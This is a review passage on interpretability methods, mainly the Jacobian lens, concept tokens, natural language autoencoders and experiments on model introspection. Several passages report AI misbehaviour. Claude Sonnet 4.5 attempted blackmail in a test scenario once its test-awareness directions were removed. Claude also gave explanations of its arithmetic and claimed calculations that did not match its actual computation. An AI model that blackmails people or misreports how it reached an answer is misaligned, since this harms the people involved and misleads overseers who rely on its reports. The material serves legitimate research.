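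New words can also take their meaning from images. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, taught two Qwen3-VL models one new token for a single imaginary creature and another for several of them. The captions were otherwise identical, so only the pictures showed which token was plural. The models have tied embeddings, so each trained vector was used for both input and output. After training, the models preferred verb forms that matched the new nouns in number more often than chance, though less reliably than after real nouns.

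### Learning a word from its definition

In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) trained new embeddings on definitions instead of examples. They collected texts about a concept, replaced its name with a new token, and adjusted the token's embedding until a frozen Llama 3.1 8B predicted the texts as well as possible. This method also adds the new token only to the input.

One of their tokens stood for hallucinations, meaning fluent but false statements. Using this token to tell the model not to hallucinate reduced wrong answers to factual questions from 28.7% to 21.9%, but it also reduced correct answers from 25.1% to 17.6%, because the model declined to answer more often. The same instruction with the ordinary word "hallucinations" had a similar effect, so the new token added nothing useful.

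A token for "recasting" did better. In language teaching, recasting means repeating a learner's sentence in corrected form without pointing out the mistake. The table shows how the model responded to 306 answers by schoolchildren, 215 of which contained errors.

| How the prompt asked for recasting | Faulty answers recast | Correct answers needlessly corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 23.3% | 7.7% |
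| The word "recasting" | 16.7% | 70.3% |
| The new token | 62.3% | 53.8% |
| The word and its full definitions | 94.0% | 90.1% |

The new token conveyed the technique better than its English name did. The full definitions produced even more recasts, so ordinary language could express the concept. But they also led to more needless corrections and made the model more likely to omit a follow-up question. A new word can therefore be a convenient abbreviation even if it doesn't add a new idea.

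The method was less successful with new facts. Sastre and Rosá trained one token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower and another on a 35-page article about the "Austral Tower", an invented landmark in Montevideo. With the Eiffel Tower token, the model answered correctly, since it had already learned the facts and only had to identify the tower. With the Austral Tower token, it described a large tower in Montevideo but made up the builder, the height and the construction date. When completing a sentence about the tower's location, it gave Buenos Aires a higher probability than Montevideo.

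This doesn't prove that one embedding is too small to hold the facts. In earlier work, the same researchers and others trained single embeddings from which a frozen model could reproduce a long text exactly. The tower tokens were also trained for only three passes over their text, compared with at least 200 for the other two concepts. Spreading many facts over separate passages may have been a poor way to teach them.

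### Rewarding meanings instead of adding words

*Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) keeps the same vocabulary but changes what training rewards. After "practice the following sun", a model might give "safety" and "protection" a probability of 32% each. If the text continues with "safety", ordinary training lowers the probability of "protection" as if it were wrong. Conceptizer rewards the model for predicting the actual next word and also for predicting words that mean the same in that context.

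It uses a fixed list of 9,061 concepts, each a group of words that can replace one another in some context. During training, it converts the probabilities of tokens into probabilities of concepts:

P(c) = Σ_v p(v) / n_v

The sum covers every token v that belongs to concept c, and n_v is the number of concepts v belongs to. "Safety" belongs to 9 concepts and "protection" to 22, so they contribute about 3.6% and 1.5% to the concept they share, or 5.1% in total. The training target for that concept is 68.7%, so training raises the probability of the words that belong to it. The full loss is a weighted sum of this concept loss, the usual next-token loss, and a penalty for drifting from the original model elsewhere in the text.

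Zheng and Shani trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. In the sun example, the smallest Llama ended up assigning a probability of 42.1% to "protection" and 25.5% to "safety", compared with 38.6% and 34.0% after ordinary training on the same text. The models scored 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on science questions than after ordinary training, but they became slightly worse at predicting text overall.

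The benefit may not come from the concepts. Zheng and Shani also tried putting the extra weight only on the word that came next, not on its synonyms. This version did about as well on the benchmarks, although it gave the synonyms less probability. Concept targets covered less than 0.25% of the training positions, so a broader test might produce different results.

Conceptizer can teach a model that several words fit the same meaning, but it can't supply a word for a meaning that has none, because the output vocabulary stays the same. Its concepts consist of existing words, and it leaves out terms without a suitable synonym, such as "insulin".

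## What the logit lens and the Jacobian lens can show

Researchers face a similar restriction when they try to read content that a model hasn't written, because the simplest methods describe a vector only with tokens in the vocabulary. These methods include the logit lens and a refinement of it, the Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026. Both can reveal intermediate steps that never appear in a model's answer. Other methods describe vectors in phrases or paragraphs, which can express more but are harder to check.

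### Why the logit lens fails in early layers

The logit lens applies the model's output step to vectors from earlier layers. The model learned that step only on vectors from the last layer, so using the lens means assuming that a direction has the same meaning at every layer. This assumption holds fairly well near the end of the network, where only a few layers can still change the vector, but less well in earlier layers.

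Suppose vectors have two entries, and the unembedding matrix has the row (0, 1) for "Mars" and (1, 0) for "general". If an early layer represents Mars as (1, 0) and later layers convert this to (0, 1), the logit lens will show "general" at the early layer, because it applies the unembedding matrix before the vector has been converted.

Something similar seems to happen in Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a prompt that requires the model to think of Mars and then answer "red". In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the paper that introduced the Jacobian lens, the logit lens shows "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58% of the network.

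Belrose and colleagues had tried to correct this problem in 2023, in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. They called it "representational drift". For each layer, they trained a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ to convert the layer's vectors before the output step:

softmax(W_U norm(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ))

Training adjusted both to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The readouts then approached that prediction smoothly from layer to layer.

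But a lens trained to predict the answer may show the answer before the model has computed it. On the Mars prompt, the tuned lens shows "red" starting 38% of the way through the network, where the other lenses still show earlier steps or noise. In the first third of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens comes almost entirely from b_ℓ, a vector that is the same for every input and so can't reveal anything about a particular one.

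### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, who developed the Jacobian lens at Anthropic, measured cause and effect instead of training a predictor. They calculated how the final vectors would change if the vector at an earlier layer changed slightly. For vectors with d entries, the result is a d × d matrix called the Jacobian, which lists how strongly each entry of the earlier vector affects each entry of the final one. They averaged it over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

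J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average covers all positions t and, for each of them, all positions t′ from t onward. It therefore includes effects on the current prediction and on later ones. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by J_ℓ and apply the usual output step:

softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The Jacobian lens would be the same as the logit lens if J_ℓ left every vector unchanged. In the two-entry example, J_ℓ would swap the entries, and the Jacobian lens would correctly show "Mars". On the real prompt, it shows "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers.

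The averaging separates what the model could say from what it is about to say. In the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening the direction for "spider" should make "8" more likely. The same change might favor "web" in a story about a dusty cellar and "tarantula" in a list of unusual pets. These effects depend on the context, so they mostly cancel out over a thousand prompts. The remaining effect, which many contexts share, is that the model becomes more likely to say "spider" at some point.

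Later positions matter because models often retrieve information before they use it. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The model retrieves "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" isn't a likely next word there. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind and wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation, attributes most of the Jacobian lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to these effects on later positions.

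He also explains why the Jacobian avoids the tuned lens's mistake. A predictor trained on whole vectors, such as the tuned lens, learns what later layers usually derive from a concept. The Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to set off that processing, so it stays closer to what the vector contains now.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared the three lenses on six kinds of prompts, each requiring a known intermediate step that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted answer. The Jacobian lens found these steps most reliably in all six, though its lead over the logit lens was modest in two. On two-step questions, removing the Jacobian lens's direction for the intermediate step changed the output about twice as much as removing either other lens's direction. The Jacobian lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which the researchers call "a feature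 rather than a defect".

### The part of a vector that a model can report

The Jacobian lens assigns one direction per token at each layer. Enough of these directions together can reproduce any vector, so the J-space is defined as the set of combinations of only a few, typically up to 25. It accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the model's vectors. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space seems to hold intermediate content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the network. Before that range, the readouts are mostly noise, and after it, they switch to the token the model is about to write.

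These directions were bound to affect what a model reports, because the method selects them for that effect. The small effect of the rest of the vector was less predictable. To compare the two, the researchers built a vector for each concept without using the lens and split it into a J-space part, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. They then asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Replacing the J-space part of the chosen concept with that of another concept put the new concept among the five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Replacing the remainder, with the change scaled to the same size, did so in 5%.

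The J-space also matters for reasoning that the model doesn't write down. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the question about legs, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 90 two-step questions, swapping the J-space part of the intermediate concept's representation produced the answer that matched the new concept 61% of the time. Swapping the rest of the representation did so 28% of the time, and only 6% when the researchers also kept that swap from altering the J-space in later layers.

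Swapping intermediate concepts, such as the animal, took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number. If the "ant" direction already contained some of the answer "6", both swaps should work at the same depth.

Other tasks don't depend on the J-space, even when they use the same information. In one experiment, Claude read a Spanish passage while the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it. Yet it continued the passage in Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the model was using it for the task.

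The lens can also miss information that the model is using. Claude tracks the length of a line to decide where to break it, but the lens showed no numbers while the model was continuing a text. When asked for the length, the model answered 46, and numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks.

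The researchers then removed the J-space more broadly, deleting the ten strongest directions at every position in a band of layers, except those for tokens the model was likely to write next. In the most severe version, accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. The deletions barely affected sentiment classification, multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage, but made translation, summaries and sonnets much worse. Performance on math problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

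In a related experiment, the researchers disabled the 1% of attention heads in the relevant layers that most strongly copy J-space content from one position to another. The share of trials in which the model could name a concept inserted into its vectors fell from 54% to 9%. In ordinary text, the model's most likely next token changed at only 5% of positions. Disabling the same number of random heads in those layers changed 2% of next tokens and didn't reduce how often the model named the inserted concept.

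These experiments support a distinction between content that a model can report and reason with and a much larger amount of processing that doesn't depend on that content. Calling that processing "automatic" is less informative, because the researchers suggest that a task could count as automatic exactly when it doesn't need the J-space. They can't reliably predict which tasks will need it.

The distinction resembles one in global workspace theory, according to which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, and their colleagues find many similarities. They object, however, that entry into the brain's workspace is all-or-nothing, that people can hold only three or four items in mind, and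 that the theory predicts specialized neurons.

Later tests partly answered the first two objections. When the Anthropic team blended the embeddings of two countries, the middle and later layers settled on one or the other. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the lens showed only about six of them at a time. The team takes no position on whether any of this involves subjective experience.

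### Concepts without a token of their own

A concept whose name takes several tokens can appear in these lenses only in pieces, as "seahorse" did in Vogel's analysis. When Claude read emails that gave it an opportunity for blackmail, the Jacobian lens showed "black", and the researchers had to recognize it as the start of a longer word. A list of tokens also leaves out how the concepts relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a fact about spiders or a question about them.

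Both lenses produce top tokens even when no token fits, as the output step does. This may be why the logit lens showed "legs" for a squiggle. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues also found readouts they couldn't interpret, which might be noise, concepts without a single-token name, or meaningful content they didn't recognize.

The lens also works poorly for numbers. In one test, the researchers replaced a country, month, animal or number with another of its kind and checked whether the model's answers to various questions changed to match. They did in 76 of 192 trials, most reliably for countries and poorly for numbers. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them along directions that don't match the number tokens. So when a lens doesn't show the correct number in the counting studies, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

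Some of the noise in early layers comes from the Jacobian lens itself. In *R-lens*, Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026) suspected that errors build up when the calculation runs backward through many layers, so their version treats some nonlinear steps as fixed in that calculation. In a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, their lens shows "Japan" at the word "sushi" at layer 2, compared with layer 14 for the original. The advantage was absent in the smallest models they tested and grew with model size.

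In nearly all models, removing the new directions also reduced accuracy more than removing the original ones did, so the early readouts aren't just loose associations. Many of these readouts are less informative, though, because they are only the current token or a similar one.

### Telling "black hole" from "hole black"

Adding the vectors for single tokens doesn't solve the problem of longer names, because "black" plus "hole" gives the same sum as "hole" plus "black". In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) construct a separate vector for the whole phrase, using a two-stage method called Concept Lens.

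In the first stage, the model receives the original prompt and one of the tokens that the Jacobian lens ranked highly, such as "black", and generates phrases by completing the token to form a concept. In the second stage, the researchers give the model a fixed instruction to remember each phrase, followed by the sentence that Paris is the capital of France. They average the vectors from the Paris sentence and subtract the usual values at those positions. Because the sentence is the same for every phrase, the remaining vector should mainly reflect the phrase. The phrase's score depends on how closely this vector matches the original one after both pass through the lens.

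In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to name the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", but the model first has to identify the object. The Jacobian lens ranked "black" eighth, while Concept Lens gave its highest score to "black hole".

Gong and colleagues tested five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters on 2,400 such prompts. They compared their method with Anthropic's Template Lens, which also handles longer names, but only those on a list prepared in advance. The table shows how often the correct concept ranked in the top ten.

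| Method | Concept among the top ten |
|---|---|
| Concept Lens with the Jacobian lens | 36.6% |
| Concept Lens with R-lens | 54.5% |
| Template Lens | 21.7% |

Template Lens did badly partly because its list contained only 25.7% of the correct concepts. With the correct concept added to every method's candidates, Concept Lens ranked it in the top ten 80% to 99% of the time, and Template Lens did so 68% to 81% of the time. The main difficulty is therefore proposing the right phrase.

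Gong and colleagues tested the phrase vectors on 500 single-token words, splitting each into two pieces, such as "airport" into "air" and "port". The vector built from the two pieces was closest to the original word's direction in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% when they averaged the pieces' vectors. The phrase vectors also influenced answers. Replacing one concept with another brought the matching answer into the top ten in 28% to 61% of trials, depending on the model and lens, compared with less than 5% for random directions of the same size.

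Concept Lens may infer the concept from the prompt rather than from the vector, since the model reads the prompt when it proposes phrases. The scoring stage reduces this risk. Replacing only the original vector, while keeping the list of phrases fixed, changed which phrase scored highest. Still, the researchers note that a model may not represent the intermediate concept at all on some of these prompts. Concept Lens also extends the readout from tokens to phrases, but it does not produce a better name for a squiggle than people already have.

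### Describing a vector in paragraphs

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models to describe vectors in ordinary prose. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first receives a vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the vector. Training rewards both parts for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers measure as

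variance explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average vector. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8, so their squared error was 20% to 40% of the error from guessing the average.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true or even readable, because the two parts could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained both parts on text summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and later penalized large departures from readable text. The descriptions still contain false statements. For example, a description of a passage about a historical dynasty might name a king the passage never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of several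 neighboring tokens.

The researchers therefore check important claims by other means. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". At the line break, the autoencoder's description suggested that the model was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference Δ to the model's own vector:

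h_new = h + α|h| Δ/|Δ|

The number α sets the strength of the change. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The method worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd. A success supports the edited claim about the rhyme, but not the other statements in the description.

In another case, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native speaker of that language. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language.

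### Attempts to repeat the results

Nanda was persuaded by Anthropic's central claim that models keep intermediate results in a shared internal format. He and two colleagues repeated several of the experiments on Qwen3.6 27B. With their lens, they found intermediate English words when the prompt was in another language, and correct spellings when a word was misspelled. The poetry and arithmetic experiments failed, which he thinks may be due to mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model.

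On two-step factual questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept. The intermediate swap may therefore have worked only because related concepts, such as France and Paris, have related vectors. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy to show whether this was why the swap worked. Anthropic's evidence on timing addresses this objection for Claude but not for Qwen.

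Nanda is also cautious about an experiment on blackmail. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never attempted blackmail in 180 runs of a test scenario, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. After the Anthropic researchers removed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model mentioned a test in only 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. One possible explanation is that silently recognizing the test had restrained the model. Another is that removing the directions kept the model from writing the words, and a text that never mentions a test leads to different continuations. Nanda recommends the lens mainly for generating hypotheses, which researchers should then test in other ways.

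The logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens in a self-described beginner's test on GPT-2. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the token to which the model assigned the highest probability of coming next. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the medium version. Calculating the Jacobian from 150 sequences instead of 30 didn't change the outcome for the smallest model.

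Anthropic also found that the Jacobian lens was the worst next-token predictor. Its poor performance on the following five tokens is more surprising, because the method includes effects on later positions. However, the test didn't cover the lens's main purpose, which is to find intermediate steps that the model never writes. The test also used GPT-2, on which the logit lens works unusually well.

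A model's small size alone may not explain the failure. In the online tutorial *The Jacobian lens*, the Jacobian lens still found more intermediate concepts than the logit lens in a model with 0.8 billion parameters, but both lenses scored close to zero on the two hardest sets of prompts.

The GPT-2 test also revealed a flaw in judging lenses by how highly they rank a token, since a lens can apparently score well by favoring common tokens whatever the input. When the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ, the Jacobian lens seemed to do better at 7 of the 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, it ranked only nine different tokens first, all of them generic filler.

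### What a readout, a probe and an intervention can establish

Suppose a model answers "8" to the question about the animal that spins webs, and a researcher wants to know whether it identified a spider first.

If the Jacobian lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, the vector there points in a direction that tends to make the model say "spider", now or later. The logit lens supports a similar conclusion only where the layer's coordinates resemble the final layer's. Neither lens shows that the model used the concept to reach its answer. If "spider" doesn't appear, the model may still represent the animal in a way that doesn't match the token.

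A probe can show that the model's vectors distinguish spiders from ants, even if no token stands for the difference. In the line-breaking task, probes recovered a character count that the Jacobian lens didn't show. But a probe may be detecting something correlated with the property instead, such as prompt length in some list experiments. Neither a probe nor a lens readout establishes that the model uses the information.

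An intervention can show that a model's answer depends on something it represents. Suppose a researcher replaces the "spider" direction in the model's activations with the "ant" direction, and the model's answer to a question about the number of legs changes from 8 to 6. The answer then depends on whatever the replacement changed. To conclude that the replacement changed the animal's identity, the researcher also has to show that random changes of the same size don't have this effect and that the "ant" direction doesn't simply contain the answer "6". The evidence is stronger if the same replacement also produces the right answers for ants on other questions. If the answer stays at 8, the model may still have identified a spider, because the replacement could have missed part of the concept.

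## What models can report about their own internal states

A researcher could also ask the model directly whether it identified a spider before it answered "8". The reply would be a self-report, a statement a model makes about its own abilities, internal states or methods. Self-reports are easy to collect, even from models whose weights are secret. But training text is full of people describing their own thoughts, so a model can write a convincing self-report whether or not it matches anything in its vectors.

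### Ability, content and method

When a model says "I can print that emoji," it is reporting an ability. If the emoji is a seahorse, the report is false because the model is wrong about Unicode, which has no seahorse emoji. A model that says it can repeat a glitch token may fail because it has no usable embedding for the token. Anyone can check these reports by asking the model to do what it says it can do.

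A model that writes "I have the number three in mind" is reporting the content of its internal state. The counting studies are relevant to such reports because they found the correct count in the vectors of models that wrote a different one. But the questions in those studies were about words and lists, not about which number the model represented. A wrong count is therefore a false statement about the word or list, and it becomes a false self-report only if the model also writes that it has that number in mind.

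A correct answer isn't evidence that a model has accurately reported how it reached that answer. A model that has memorized the number of r's in "strawberry" could answer correctly and then falsely say, "I counted letter by letter." Checking such a report requires evidence about the model's computation, which researchers have only for a few simple tasks.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

One of those tasks is addition. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The researchers traced the features that contributed to the answer and found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other determined the last digit from the memorized fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

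When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. That explanation is partly right, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But the researchers found no carried 1, and the explanation leaves out the estimate.

Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to work out for itself how to add without written steps. If so, the explanation describes how people add, and it would probably be the same whatever method the model used.

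Some of Claude's other explanations were accurate. When it explained how to find the square root of 0.64, its features represented a step it had written down, finding the square root of 64. But when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it claimed to have done a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backward to find steps that would lead there. Anthropic's method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so the researchers may have missed the cosine calculation. The addition case is stronger evidence of an inaccurate explanation because they found a different mechanism there.

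### Four criteria for introspection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) proposes four criteria for deciding whether a model's report, such as a statement that it is thinking about the ocean, counts as introspection.

- Accuracy: the model's vectors must really represent the ocean.
- Grounding: the report must depend on that representation, so that a different concept would have led to a different report.
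- Internality: this influence must not pass through text the model has already written. After three sentences about the sea, the model could infer its topic by rereading them.
- Metacognitive representation: the model must represent the fact that it has this thought before it names the thought.

A model's report expresses a representation faithfully when it is both accurate and grounded in that representation. A report can be accurate without being grounded, as when a model says it is a transformer because its training data included that statement.

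The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. If a researcher strengthens the ocean direction and asks the model what it is thinking about, the model may begin with "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would. It may then write "the ocean" only because the stronger direction has made those words the most probable. Lindsey acknowledges that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this criterion.

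### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested Claude models with concept injection. He gave a model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a word and recorded the vector a_c just before the answer. He then subtracted ā, the average vector for other words, and added the difference to the residual stream during a different conversation:

h_new = h + α(a_c − ā)

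The number α sets the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject thoughts into the model and would do so in some trials. It then asked whether the model detected an injected thought and what it was about. The injection began just before this question and continued during the answer.

A language model graded the answers. An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. The yes-or-no question matters because a tendency to write "ocean" would not by itself make the tested model write "yes".

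Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the released models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Some unreleased versions, which Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, gave many false alarms, and models with only pre-training detected injected thoughts no more often than expected from their rate of false alarms.

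The failures varied with the injection's strength and layer. The models usually missed weak injections, while strong ones made them ramble about the concept or write nonsense. In one trial, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything but added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." In another, where the injection was in a later layer, it reported the concept "amphitheaters" only after writing the word, so the report didn't meet the third criterion.

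Lindsey ruled out some simpler explanations. The injections didn't produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions. He also invited the model to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, so that it could mention the injected concept without claiming a detection. The success rate was 18%, nearly the same as before. But when he didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

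In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into a model's answer where it made no sense, then asked whether the model had meant to write it. Normally, the model called it an accident. When he also injected the bread vector before that point in the conversation, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its report therefore depended on its earlier vectors and not only on the text. Such a report can still mislead, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

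The experiments verify only that the models detected an injection and named the concept. Opus 4.1 often added that a thought felt intense or out of place, and Lindsey warns that it may have made up such details.

### Answering with a digit instead of a word

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model, under stricter conditions. They injected a concept only while the model processed an opening exchange with fixed wording, then removed the concept and asked the model about it. The model could not infer the concept from its own text, and the injection was no longer altering its vectors, so any information about the concept had to come through attention to the earlier positions.

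With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When the prompt included a summary of Lindsey's results and a document explaining how a model could access its earlier states, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

To find out whether the model could identify the concept, the researchers gave it a numbered list of nine concepts and asked for a number. They shuffled the list between trials. An injection of "cats" makes the word "cats" more likely, but it doesn't directly favor the digit 4, which might stand for cats in one list and love in the next. They measured the result as mutual information:

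I = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

Here x is the injected concept and y is the model's choice. I ranges from 0, when the choice doesn't depend on the injection, to log₂ 9 (about 3.17 bits), when the model is always right. The document raised I from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, and the best of 24 prompts reached 1.66. With that prompt, the model chose "programming" 99.9% of the time when that was the correct answer, but it never identified cats or bread. These choices were read from the logit lens at layer 62 of 64, not from the model's written answers.

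Because the model answers with a digit, a simple bias toward the concept's name can't explain its answers. But the injection could draw the model's attention to "cats" in the list, so that the model copies the number next to that word without representing that anyone injected anything.

The prompt's effect is also hard to reconcile with careful self-examination. The model was most accurate, at 84%, when a vague question followed meaningless filler text. It did about as well when falsely told that the researchers had retrained its weights as when given a correct description of the injection. In Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document reduced accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

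### Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.1 405B

An independent researcher repeated Lindsey's experiment on Llama 3.1 405B and found no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false alarms in 80 trials without one. With weaker injections, the model wrote coherent text but didn't name the injected concept, while with stronger ones it named the concept but wrote nonsense. The researcher concluded that Lindsey's result might depend on how Anthropic trains its models.

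That conclusion is too strong, because Lederman and Mahowald (2026) did find detection in the same model in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. They used 821 concepts, against two in the failed replication, and tested a wider range of layers. The table shows their highest rates among coherent answers.

| Model | Claimed to detect a thought | Named the right concept | False alarms |
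|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |

Llama did best with injections at layer 30. At layer 80, it named the right concept only 0.7% of the time. The failed replication used layers 70 to 100 and a compressed version of the weights. At a rate of 0.7%, 400 trials would produce about three successes, so finding none is not very surprising.

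Lederman and Mahowald's main finding is that the models often detected an injection without identifying it. When Qwen named a wrong concept, it chose "apple" 74.8% of the time, whatever the researchers had injected. "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial access to the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it. When the researchers put the concept's name in the conversation beforehand, identification improved more than detection did, which also suggests that detection and identification work differently.

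Even detection was less specific than it seemed, because at many layers the models were as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that they had received one themselves. At one of the better settings, Qwen reported feeling as if it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported injected thoughts of its own more often than it made either of these claims, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the result.

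### Can an outsider do as well?

Philosophers often describe introspection as privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mind that other people don't have. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which people can notice without observing their own behavior.

Comşa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a "lightweight" definition of introspection that doesn't require a model to have direct access to its internal states. A report counts as introspection if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped to cause it. In their example, a model writes a sentence about elephants and judges from the sentence whether its temperature setting is high or low.

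Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that this definition is too broad. A patient who reads a thermometer and reports a fever meets it without introspecting. They propose that a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with the same amount of computation or less.

In a test of the elephant example on four GPT and Gemini models, the models nearly always reported a high temperature when the prompt asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low temperature when it asked for a factual one, whatever the actual setting. They were also no better at judging their own temperature than at judging another model's from the same text. They were apparently judging how unusual the sentence was.

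Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, applied a similar test to grammar. For pairs of sentences, they compared the preference a model stated with the difference in the probabilities it assigned:

Δ_direct = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

If models had privileged access to their own probabilities, a model's stated preferences should match its own Δ_direct better than they match the Δ_direct of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from different random starting weights. Tests of 21 open models found no evidence of such access.

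The best evidence that models can report on their own internal states comes from *Looking Inward* (2024), in which Binder, Chua and colleagues trained models to predict properties of their own answers, such as the second character. The models predicted these properties better than other models trained on the same facts. But they failed when the answers were long, and they had no advantage in predicting whether hints would influence them. They may have succeeded by computing the answer internally and reading the property off it. This method would use information that other models lack, but it would only work for answers short enough to compute at once.

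Concept injection avoids the thermometer problem because the model's input text is the same whether or not a researcher injects anything, so an outsider who reads only that text can't detect the injection. Whether a success rate of 20% satisfies Song, Lederman and colleagues' definition depends on what else the outsider may use. A trained probe that reads the activations takes little compute to run and can detect some interventions far more reliably.

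### Detecting an injection or something unusual

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that introspection requires second-order computation as well as privileged access, meaning that the model must represent something about its own representations. Privileged access alone is not enough because every computation in a language model uses its internal vectors, including judging whether a film review is positive, and nobody calls that introspection. A simple circuit could make the model write "my activations were altered" whenever a vector became unusually long. These reports might be reliable, but the circuit would be the same kind of circuit as one that detects a positive review.

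Researchers examined experiments in which models had learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. A simple classifier that saw only the input embeddings predicted the labels as well as the models did. When the researchers derived labels unrelated to the text's meaning, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the most common label. Success in the original experiments therefore didn't require access to the activations.

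Researchers testing concept injection added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept but they did not change its activations directly. When the only possible answers were injection and no injection, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the pattern Lindsey found, but they also labeled many gaslight trials as injections. When the models could also answer that they had been manipulated through the prompt, Llama scored near chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

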